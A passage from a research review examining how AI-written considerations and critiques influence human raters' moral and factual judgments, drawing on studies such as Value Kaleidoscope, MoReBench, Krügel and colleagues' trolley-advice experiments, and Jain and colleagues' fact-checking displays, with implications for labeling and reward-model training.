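On this account, a model's safest role is to point out misreadings and false premises and to list considerations the rater may have missed. Galatolo and colleagues describe a similar philosophical proposal, a "Socratic" assistant that gives people the considerations they need and leaves the decision to them. Whether such a list helps depends on how complete and relevant it is.

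In an early test, *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties relevant to about 31,000 short situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of a moral question-answering system. GPT-4 also explained how each item was relevant and labeled it as supporting the action, opposing it or able to go either way. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, "honesty" opposes the action and "friend's well-being" supports it. The full dataset has 218,000 such items.

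Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the items, with three workers judging each one. All three called the item good in 91% of cases and agreed with its stated direction in 87%. When asked to add anything missing, workers did so only 0.35% of the time. In a further study, 613 people in the United States from varied backgrounds judged items for 100 situations, and the researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups.

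The 0.35% figure may overstate how complete GPT-4's lists are. In the same paper, Sorensen and colleagues used the data to train a smaller model, Kaleido, and asked people to compare its lists with GPT-4's. A version that gave about 11 items per situation beat GPT-4, which gave 7, on coverage 86% of the time. People may simply like longer lists. But if the longer lists did cover more, GPT-4's had gaps that readers noticed only when they saw the missing items. Writing in a missing consideration takes effort, and a plausible list gives readers little reason to keep looking. Asking people for their own considerations before showing them the model's would have been more informative.

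The more recent *MoReBench* (2025) compares models' reasoning with criteria written by experts. People with training in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each set. Some criteria cover the relevant considerations, while others cover logic, clarity, and whether the advice is useful and harmless. The researchers used a language model to grade the reasoning that other models wrote before answering.

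The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met roughly half of the criteria for identifying considerations, with scores from 32% to 69%. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients. But the models met about four fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice.

These scores don't show that people would do better. When experts wrote strong answers of about 500 words, they averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. The models were also reasoning towards an answer, and might find more considerations if they only had to list them. Newer models may have improved.

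One group of experts argued for one course of action in each dilemma, another group argued for the opposite, and their answers scored about equally. So the criteria seem to reward thorough reasoning whichever side it favors. This suggests that a labeling team could have something like an answer key for considerations even without one for the verdict. For example, experts could agree that a good comment on the dementia reply mentions the mother's request while disagreeing about whether the reply deserves a 2 or a 4.

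*MoReBench* also has a smaller set of 150 dilemmas in which the researchers told models to reason within a given ethical theory. Models did best with Kantian ethics, which centers on duties, and utilitarianism, which centers on total well-being (about 65% each). They did worse with virtue ethics, which centers on character (58%), and contractarianism, which centers on rules that self-interested people would agree to (57%). If that pattern carries over to critiques, a model would readily mention the broken promise and the mother's distress, but might less often bring up what kind of son or daughter the user wants to be.

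A moral assistant has to turn an abstract value into a rule for the situation, then judge whether an action follows that rule. In the dementia case, a model might start with loyalty, derive "keep the promise not to lie to her", and conclude that saying he is at work breaks it. Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 openly available models, none of them reasoning models, on both steps. All but one were better at applying rules than at deriving them. Gemma 3 12B, one of the best, reasoned acceptably in 98% of cases when applying rules and 80% when deriving them. Most models scored between 40% and 55% on deriving rules. The automatic grader was right only about three quarters of the time, so these figures are rough.

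The harder step matters most for finding what a rater has overlooked, but it already involves moral judgment, since loyalty could equally yield "spare her the grief". A model that presents one of these rules as what loyalty requires has started to argue for a verdict, even if it never states one.

### How a list of true considerations can mislead

Every item on a list can be true and relevant, and the list can still be slanted because of what it leaves out. A formula from Sorensen and colleagues makes this easy to see. They turned Kaleido's lists into an overall judgment of an action *a* by adding up the considerations *v*:

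V(a) = sum over v of R(v|a) × V(v|a)

R is how relevant the consideration is, from 0 to 1, and V(v|a) is its direction, positive if it supports the action and negative if it opposes it. Take four considerations about telling the mother that her husband is at work, with made-up numbers:

| Consideration | Relevance | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It spares her fresh grief | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |
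| It calms her quickly | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| It breaks her request | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| The family has to keep up the story | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The total is +0.1, which is close to undecided. Without the request it is +1.0, clearly in favor of the lie. Without the fresh grief it is −0.8, clearly against. Raters don't add up reasons like this, but a rater who relies on the list will probably move in the same direction. Sorensen and colleagues present a similar operation as a strength of their system, because users can give zero weight to values they don't want to consider, but it becomes a problem when the model leaves out a consideration without the rater knowing.

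The slant can arise without anyone intending it. Kaleido produces 100 candidate items, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates, and an item can be lost at any of these stages. Software that compares wording and meaning may treat "honesty" and "keeping a promise" as duplicates, although the mother's request gives the family a reason that ordinary honesty doesn't. The relevance score is also a weak guide to what people find relevant. Kaleido learned it from GPT-4's output, so it mostly predicts whether GPT-4 would have listed the item, and its correlation with how many people found an item relevant was only about 0.3.

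A model that adds items until nothing is missing can generate far-fetched reasons to fill out a side. Sorensen and colleagues checked for this with 20 extreme situations, 10 clearly good and 10 clearly bad, and found that Kaleido never produced a reason against the good actions or for the bad ones. This is reassuring but covers only the easiest cases.

Omissions are harder for a rater to catch than false statements. She can look up whether doctors always recommend the lie, but to notice a missing consideration she would have to think of it herself, which the list was supposed to help her do.

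## How far does AI advice move moral verdicts, and is it the argument that moves them?

A slanted comment biases a label only if raters follow it. In most studies of whether people follow AI advice, participants read a moral dilemma and a chatbot's answer, then give their own verdict. Their verdicts moved a long way toward the advice, and in one large experiment they moved just as far when the advice came without the chatbot's arguments.

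### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, soon after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. As they reworded the question, its answers sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They kept three answers on each side.

In December 2022, researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States and gave each one of two trolley dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Each person first read one of ChatGPT's answers, credited either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and then said what they thought was right.

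The advice changed verdicts in both dilemmas and had a larger effect in the bridge dilemma. Among people who read ChatGPT's advice to sacrifice the stranger, 63% thought pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to. When the moral advisor was the source, the figures were 72% and 17%. The dilemma and its facts were identical and only the side of the advice differed, so the advice steered the verdicts.

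The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell directly which advice had more effect. In the Japanese experiment in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 27% of participants judged pushing the man appropriate before they had read any AI text. If the Americans started out near that figure, the advice against pushing changed little and the advice in favor caused most of the shift. That comparison is rough, because the two experiments differed in country and answer scale.

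The reported gaps may also be too large, because Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. People who skim advice are probably less likely to follow it and less likely to remember it, so the gap among all 1,851 people was probably smaller.

When asked whether they would have made the same judgment without advice, 80% of participants said yes. Many of them may have been right, so the researchers also worked out which verdict each person believed she would have given on her own. If people could discount the advice accurately, these imagined verdicts would have been about the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, they differed in the direction of the advice, in both dilemmas and for both sources. Participants also tended to see others as easier to influence than themselves, as only 67% said the other participants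 would have made the same judgment without advice. A labeling team therefore learns little by asking raters whether a comment swayed them.

### The same advice without its arguments

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people followed ChatGPT because it gave reasons. They ran the experiment in May 2023, using the bridge dilemma and one of the original answers for each side. Each answer had one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. They made a second version of each without the argument, and again credited every version either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. After the same kind of comprehension check, 1,269 people remained. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

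| Advisor named | Argument shown | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Removing the argument didn't shrink the gap for either advisor. If anything, the gap was slightly larger with bare advice, but none of the differences between reasoned and bare advice was statistically significant. With about 160 people per condition, the researchers could have missed an effect of several points.

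Participants noticed the arguments, rating ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with one (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29). They also rated ChatGPT as less of a moral authority than the moral advisor. But their verdicts did not reflect either opinion.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant to decide, so they take any advice as an easy way out and then justify this to themselves. In support, they point out that people who followed the advice found the identical text more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT than to the moral advisor, as if to make up for ChatGPT's lower standing. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't measure how unpleasant people found the choice.

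The bridge dilemma already contains the main considerations on both sides, namely five lives against one and the wrong of using a person as a tool, so someone who reads only "push him" may supply the argument herself. If so, the written argument was redundant, and it would be wrong to say that people ignored reasons.

Either way, the result limits what a labeling team can infer from a changed label. Suppose a rater gives the dementia reply a 4, then reads "2 out of 5. The reply makes a false medical claim and passes over the mother's request" and changes her score to 2. If raters who read only "2 out of 5" change their scores just as often, the team can't tell from her change alone whether she weighed the request or deferred to the number.

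To find out what the reasons contributed, the team would have to compare two gaps:

effect of reasons = gap with verdict and reasons − gap with verdict alone

In the bridge experiment, this difference was −11 points for ChatGPT (43 − 54) and −2 points for the moral advisor (57 − 59). Even when the difference is near zero, the argument may have persuaded some people who would otherwise have changed their answer because of the verdict, leaving the total the same.

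This result applies most directly to the most leading form of assistance, a suggested verdict with reasons. The advice Krügel and colleagues showed people always included a verdict, so they didn't test how people respond to considerations alone.

### An experiment in which reasons seemed to matter

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reached a different conclusion about reasons. In the study, 165 people in four groups answered 18 dilemmas. One group answered alone. Two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an independent AI, though a human operator was playing recordings. For one of these groups the voice gave only its answer, and for the other it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The fourth group joined a video call in which six actors gave the same scripted answers. On 12 of the dilemmas, the voice or the actors chose an answer that most people would find wrong.

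The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people 0.80 standard deviations more than the AI that gave only answers, and about as much as the actors did. Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that people were going along with the actors in public. In the group that heard the AI give reasons, only 2.6% differed.

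The measure of influence is hard to interpret. The researchers measured how far people's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers and counted a small distance as conformity. They write that the predicted answers came from the group that answered alone. If so, a small distance would mean that people had resisted the AI, which would reverse the result. The interviews do fit the researchers' interpretation, however. Participants who heard only answers called the AI soulless or badly trained, while those who heard reasons tended to describe it as well informed about ethics.

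If the result holds, the two experiments may be compatible. Krügel and colleagues' participants read one piece of advice on one question. Participants in the conformity experiment heard a machine give a series of objectionable answers, and a machine that does this without explanation soon looks broken. Raters are closer to the second case because they work with the same assistant on many items. Bare verdicts might sway them at first but influence them less over time, while a model that explained itself could stay credible for longer.

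### Considerations without a verdict, and how long the effect lasts

Considerations can also change people's moral judgments without a stated verdict. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight everyday events were on a scale from 1 to 9. One event, for example, was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each event before and after a five-minute conversation with a chatbot. For four events, they talked to an ethics coach instructed not to state which way it was pushing. For the other four, the chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

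| Events | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach pushed toward stricter ratings (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Coach pushed toward milder ratings (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The data suggest that the effect lasted for the two weeks, but the evidence that it grew is weak. The researchers write that it strengthened, based on larger standardized effect sizes at the end, but the ratings after two weeks weren't significantly different from those just after the conversation.

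Some of the change in ratings could also have happened without the coach's influence. The coach pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle on a second try anyway. The average for neutral conversations wouldn't reveal this drift, because it combines high and low ratings, which would move in opposite directions. The researchers report ruling out this explanation with additional analyses. A stricter test would also have included a coach that pushed people further toward the extremes.

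Participants found the coach and the neutral chatbot about equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted only a little just after the conversations, and overall this shift was gone two weeks later. If people had really come to see an act as worse, we might expect them to want a harsher punishment too. The researchers reply that punishment is a separate judgment and that they had instructed the coach to change only the ratings of immorality.

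Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether chatbots that openly reasoned from a moral theory had a lasting effect on people's verdicts. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One followed deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other followed utilitarianism. In their first preregistered study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

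The researchers wanted to measure two leanings separately: refusing to do harm, and counting consequences. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may have a strong objection to killing or may just care little about numbers, and one answer can't show which. They therefore used ten dilemmas in which a harmful act brings the better outcome, so that the two theories conflict, and ten in which it doesn't, so that both reject it. In its standard form, the method computes a utilitarian score U and a deontological score D from how often a person rejects the harm:

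U = P(reject | theories agree) − P(reject | theories conflict)

D = P(reject | theories conflict) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas where the theories agree and in 5 of the 10 where they conflict has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If she rejects the harm in only 3 of the 10 conflicting cases after talking to the utilitarian chatbot, her U rises to 0.6, while her D falls only slightly, to 0.75. On this measure, consequences now count for more in her verdicts, but her objection to harm is almost as strong as before.

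The deontological chatbot raised people's D and left U about the same, and the utilitarian chatbot did the reverse. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in D and 0.98 in U. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Memory may explain some of the remaining difference, since people were answering the same 20 dilemmas for the third time.

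Everyone in the first study talked to a chatbot. The second, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. The utilitarian chatbot raised U by 0.67 standard deviations and didn't significantly change D.

Participants then gave their views on 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by raising participants' D scores, reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies, while the utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because it relies on the link between D scores and policy views, and the researchers couldn't assign D scores at random.

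Lasting effects of AI advice are a problem for labeling teams as well as for the people advised. A team might give the same rater some items with AI comments and some without, and treat her labels on the second set as her own opinions. If she has already absorbed the model's way of weighing promises against comfort, those labels will partly reflect it. The same effect may explain why Bulian and colleagues' climate raters reported more problems after earlier work with an assistant.

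### Who changes their verdict, and whom they want to hear

The Japanese experiment gives the clearest evidence on who changes their mind. Its 130 participants, aged 19 to 28 or 65 to 83, judged both trolley dilemmas on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument to it. The researchers had prepared the counterarguments with GPT-4o in autumn 2024, so everyone who took the same side of a dilemma saw the same text. After reading it aloud and judging again, 32% of participants reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma and 37% did in the bridge dilemma.

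These figures probably overstate the effect of the arguments. No group judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument, so the researchers couldn't subtract ordinary changes of mind. A move from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") also counted as a reversal. People who have just read an argument aloud in front of an experimenter may also feel she expects them to respond to it.

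In both dilemmas, participants who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, as were less confident participants in the switch dilemma. Neither general trust in AI nor earlier use of chatbots made a detectable difference, so screening out raters who trust AI too much would probably not remove those whom comments influence most. How much comments influence a rater may depend more on the item and on how settled the rater's view of it is.

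Most people would expect raters to hesitate on contested items. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025), in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, used such a case, where an employee refuses to help a colleague known for not helping others. Most participants rated the refusal close to neutral. The companion article *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* explains that they then read a manager's verdict that the refusal was good or bad. They accepted it about as readily from an AI manager as from a human one.

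This null result concerns the source of the judgment. The judgment itself could still have influenced people, because the researchers measured how far participants accepted the manager's verdict, not whether they changed their own. In a second experiment, participants saw two managers disagree. They preferred the AI to the human only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. One possible explanation in the companion article is that a person who approves seems to endorse revenge, while an AI seems to be applying a rule.

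Both this study and the experiments by Krügel and colleagues suggest that telling raters a comment came from a machine does little to protect them from its influence. Whether the advisor shares a person's values may matter more, at least for which advisors that person wants to hear from. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisors to each of eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a person who ranks caring for family above achievement might have to choose between a promotion and time with her children. The first advisor recommends keeping the time because being present is how she cares for them. The second also recommends keeping it, but because staying free will help her career later. The third recommends the promotion because the money will support her children.

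Participants most often chose the advisor that argued from their values for the opposite decision. It received 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both their values and their decision and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. One possible reason is that people ask for advice to hear an alternative, and will listen to one that starts from what they care about.

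Participants never gave their own answer to the dilemmas, so this finding does not measure changes in their verdicts. "Opposite" means opposite to what their questionnaire scores favored. The preference disappeared when they later picked advisors for new tasks without seeing the advisors' replies.

Even so, the result adds to the bridge dilemma experiments. Reasons may affect whom people choose to listen to, even if they add little to the effect of advice people have already read. A comment that argues against a rater's score in terms of her own values may be useful to her, because she can test it against a standard she accepts, but it may also be especially effective at steering her. The study doesn't show how often such a comment would change her score.

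### Could the changed verdicts be better ones?

A defender of AI comments could reply that raters should change their minds when they hear a good argument. A rater who never did would be no use as a judge. The paper on the Japanese experiment notes that its dilemmas have no correct answers, so the results can't show whether a reversal reflects sensible updating, conformity or undue persuasion.

If a moral question has a right answer, giving people opposite advice can't improve everyone's verdict. Among people who read ChatGPT's advice without an argument, 77% of those told to push approved of pushing, compared with 23% of those told not to. If ChatGPT gave each answer half of the time, half of all verdicts would be wrong, whether pushing is right or wrong.

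The defender could reply that the bridge dilemma has no right answer, and that a better verdict is one a person has thought through more carefully. Both groups could then have improved even though they ended up further apart. This reply is less convincing because advice without arguments gave people no new reasons to consider, yet it moved them just as much as advice with arguments. Still, the advice alone may have prompted some of them to think, by making them wonder why anyone would recommend pushing a man off a bridge.

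A more serious reply is that companies wouldn't use a model that picks sides at random, and a critic that is usually right would improve raters' labels whether they weighed its reasons or deferred to it. That may well be true, and for claims with an answer key a team can check how often the critic is right. But if raters mostly defer, their labels mostly repeat the model's verdicts, which the company could collect more cheaply without raters. Companies ask people in order to get a judgment that doesn't come from the model. On a contested item, which has no answer key, only such a judgment would reveal that the model had weighed the considerations badly.

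The effect on training could be large. Suppose raters chose between a chatbot reply that approves of pushing the stranger and one that rejects it, and 77% sided with the AI comment they were shown, as Krügel and colleagues' participants did after bare advice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap in favor of approval would be ln(77/23), about 1.21, if the comment recommended pushing, and about −1.21 if it recommended against it. A reward model would learn opposite preferences of equal strength from the same two replies.

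### From trolleys to chatbot replies

A labeling project probably won't see a 50-point gap, partly because raters don't usually judge trolley dilemmas. Krügel and colleagues chose the bridge dilemma for their second experiment because advice had influenced people so strongly in the first, which left room to see what the argument contributed. In the Hong Kong experiment, judgments of everyday wrongs changed less, by an average of half a point to a little over one point on a nine-point scale. The change was smallest in Park and colleagues' collection of moral ratings, the closest to real labeling, where 6.9% of the reconfirmed ratings changed, though raters there saw no argument.

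The dilemmas also leave out the best case for comments, where a comment corrects a rater's factual mistake. They include all the facts, so a comment can only argue about how much each one matters. A rater who lowers her score for the dementia reply after learning that doctors disagree has corrected a false belief. A labeling team should expect some changes of this kind from comments, but the dilemma experiments can't show how common they would be.

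The raters also differ from the participants, most of whom had no policy to apply and answered each dilemma once or a few times. A written rule that caps the score for advice to deceive gives a rater a firm basis for judgment, and the Japanese results suggest that people with settled judgments are harder to sway. A vague policy does not protect raters in this way.

The chatbot reply that a rater judges can itself be moral advice. The dementia reply, for example, backs its advice with the supposed agreement of doctors. If people tend to adopt whatever advice they read, a rater who sees no comment may already lean toward the reply when she scores it. A critique could then partly undo the reply's influence instead of adding a new one. The study by Krügel and colleagues can't show whether this would happen, because each participant read advice from only one side.

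## What do raters do when the model's comment is wrong?

Trolley dilemmas have no answer key, so experiments with them can measure how much advice changes people's judgments but not how much bad advice reduces their accuracy. Researchers have measured that loss of accuracy in tasks with known answers, such as fact-checking, where it was greatest when raters saw a wrong verdict together with its reasoning.

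### One assistant, nine displays

The most informative experiment, by Jain and colleagues, used AI-written sentences and changed only what raters saw, keeping the assistant and the sentences the same. The assistant, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and then judged the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, kept the most common judgment, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence. The answer key was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

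Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant matched the answer key 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for raters recruited online. The researchers therefore used the assistant's labels where its confidence was high and gave people the rest. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, so raters who always followed it would be wrong on about four in ten.

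The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and another saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The rest saw search results, search results with quoted evidence, or combinations of evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. The table gives the accuracy of three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
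|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row (0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 ≈ 69.8). The paper also gives the unassisted group's overall accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits the two columns beside it.

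Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the assistant was right, and when the assistant was wrong, raters did about as well as those working alone. Adding reasoning and judgments helped raters even more on the sentences the assistant got right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points on the ones it got wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall accuracy of 69.8% does not show how heavily raters over-relied on the assistant.

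Showing the overall judgment with a confidence score but no reasoning also significantly reduced accuracy when the assistant was wrong. Accuracy fell less when raters saw only a judgment or only reasoning, and these drops could be due to chance. Showing the two opposed outputs did not significantly reduce accuracy, but did not improve it either.

Jain and colleagues point out a limit to the good result for evidence. They sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final judgment was right, but an assistant can quote accurately and still reach a wrong judgment by reasoning badly about the quotations. Some raters in the "assistant wrong" column may therefore have been reading good evidence. The result shows that raters can recover from a model's bad reasoning if they see its sources instead, but not that they can recover from badly chosen sources.

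The harm from the leading displays is also better established than the benefit from evidence. The researchers compared nine displays with one unassisted group, and the gain from evidence was significant at p = 0.023, which is modest support given nine comparisons. When they repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate raters, the gain was smaller (72.4% against 68.9%) and no longer significant. The loss from wrong judgments with reasoning was significant at p < 0.001 and reappeared in the bonus experiment.

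### When the more persuasive display would win

These figures don't make evidence the best choice for every task. If the assistant is right on a share p of the items, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy when it is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

In the table, raters are about 7 points more accurate with the reasoning-and-judgments display than with the evidence display when the assistant is right, and about 19 points less accurate when it is wrong. The two displays break even when the assistant is right about 74% of the time. Above that rate, a team that cares only about accuracy should show the full reasoning and let raters rely on it, provided its raters react as these did. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

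A team can check a sample to estimate p for factual comments, such as the one about doctors, but not for comments about how much the mother's request should count.

Collecting several ratings per item, the usual safeguard, can also make labels worse. Majority voting raised unassisted accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 80.6%, but it improves accuracy only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose five raters judge each sentence and err independently. If each has a 61.5% chance of being right, as unassisted raters did on the sentences the assistant got wrong, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If the assistant's reasoning lowers that chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 41% of the time, and adding more raters would lower that further.

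### Warnings, pay and practice

Raters were told in the tutorial that the assistant was still learning and that they should be critical of it. The assistant's on-screen box had "experimental" in its title, with a note underneath that the information could mislead. Every assisted group saw these warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they reduced over-reliance, but they didn't prevent it.

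Paying for accuracy didn't prevent it either. In the bonus experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus seems to have made unassisted raters more careful with the harder material, since their accuracy on sentences the assistant got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the bonus.

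Raters took longer with every display than when working alone, so their over-reliance did not come from rushing either. A long time spent on an item therefore does not show that the rater reached the label independently.

Practice changed the results more. In a later round, the researchers invited back the same pool of raters, many of whom had done a lot of fact-checking by then. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the fullest display, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, that display was not significantly worse than working alone.

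Skilled raters may already find most of what the evidence would show them, so the assistant adds little except its mistakes. But practice may not be the whole cause. Raters who return to a task may have been better at it from the start, and in this round the same person could take part under several displays. People who label moral content for a living are closer to the returning raters. An assistant that helps them in their first week might make their labels worse by the tenth, and a team that tested it only once, on newcomers, wouldn't notice.

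### Explanations of hateful posts

Whether a post is hateful is usually judged by what other people think, whereas fact-checkers can look up the answer. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested how a model's explanations change judgments about hateful posts. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, but the design is useful because the researchers deliberately made the model argue for the wrong side.

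The researchers took 100 tweets from a dataset in which three annotators had labeled each tweet. The annotators had disagreed on half of the 100. For each tweet, GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why the tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, so one of the two always contradicted the annotators' majority. The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States, who scored how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5, either with no explanation or after reading GPT-3's text. The table gives the average scores for short, direct explanations.

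| Annotators' majority label | No explanation | Told why it is hateful | Told why it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 |

The explanations steered people most on the tweets that the annotators had called harmless, where the score differed by nearly a full point depending on which side GPT-3 took. On the hateful tweets, the explanation that agreed with the label made no difference to the score, which was already high, and the one that contradicted the label lowered it.

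Readers could tell that some of the arguments were bad. They rated the explanations of why hateful tweets weren't hateful only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness and 2.35 for soundness, but they still scored those tweets 0.39 points lower than people who had read no explanation. In the bridge dilemma, too, people's opinion of the advice barely predicted whether they followed it.

Longer explanations misled people less. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, its explanations for the wrong side no longer changed the average score significantly. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted arguments to defend a wrong label at length, and that readers noticed. But among the fact-checkers, displays that included the assistant's reasoning caused the worst losses. Perhaps readers resist reasoning that is visibly strained but are misled when it is fluent. If so, this protection will have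 shrunk as models have improved.

Wang and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure is weaker than it sounds, because a tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who didn't. Two such panels would sometimes disagree by chance, especially on tweets that had already split the annotators, and the study had no second panel without explanations to measure how often. The baseline is also questionable, because the panels that saw no explanation gave the supposedly harmless tweets an average of 3.16, slightly above the middle of the scale. The difference between the two explanations doesn't depend on the comparison with these panels.

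The researchers also asked GPT-3 only for a tweet's context, without mentioning hate, which is close to what a labeling team might call neutral background. One tweet told someone to ban the Nazis before worrying about what its writer was tweeting. GPT-3 explained that the tweet referred to a recent controversy over Twitter banning abusive users, which the tweet doesn't mention. Three people who had seen no explanation scored the tweet 2, 2 and 4, and three who had read this background scored it 3, 4 and 3. This is only one tweet, but over the whole set the background significantly lowered the scores of tweets labeled not hateful, so GPT-3's text was not neutral even without a verdict.

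### Biased advice that looks reasonable each time

In both of those experiments, each wrong comment was wrong about a particular sentence or tweet. Each piece of advice can also be defensible on its own while the overall pattern is wrong, which is harder to notice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this in hiring. They had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each job, the participant read five résumés and picked three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study.

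Each participant did this four times, once alone and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. In one round the recommendations favored neither group. In another they were moderately biased, either at rates the researchers had measured in real language models or at the same rates in the opposite direction. In the third they were severely biased, and the AI recommended only white candidates or only non-white ones.

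Participants who worked alone or with neutral recommendations chose the two groups equally often. Those given biased recommendations favored whichever group the AI favored, whether or not this matched common stereotypes about who does which job, so their own prejudices can't explain the result.

People followed the AI's recommendations about 90% of the time even under severe bias, when it recommended candidates from only one group. Wilson says in a University of Washington article that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases", but people resisted even obvious bias only a little.

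The four candidates were equally good, so any single decision to choose the two that the AI recommended was easy to defend. The bias appeared only across many decisions, and each participant saw only a few. Wilson and colleagues found that even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still vulnerable to them under certain circumstances.

One intervention helped somewhat. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links two ideas (here, race and social status), were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. A labeling team could look for a similar exercise that makes raters think about their own judgment before they see the model's, but this test was specific to race and may not carry over.

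### Who accepts a wrong suggestion

Choosing raters carefully might help, but the evidence is mixed on whether their attitudes toward AI matter. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, trust in AI didn't predict who reversed a verdict on trolley dilemmas, but that study had only 130 participants. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment on a task with an answer key, found that attitudes toward AI did matter.

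Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. On each screen, they judged whether a value given "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers had written the values and put errors into some of them. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which contained an error.

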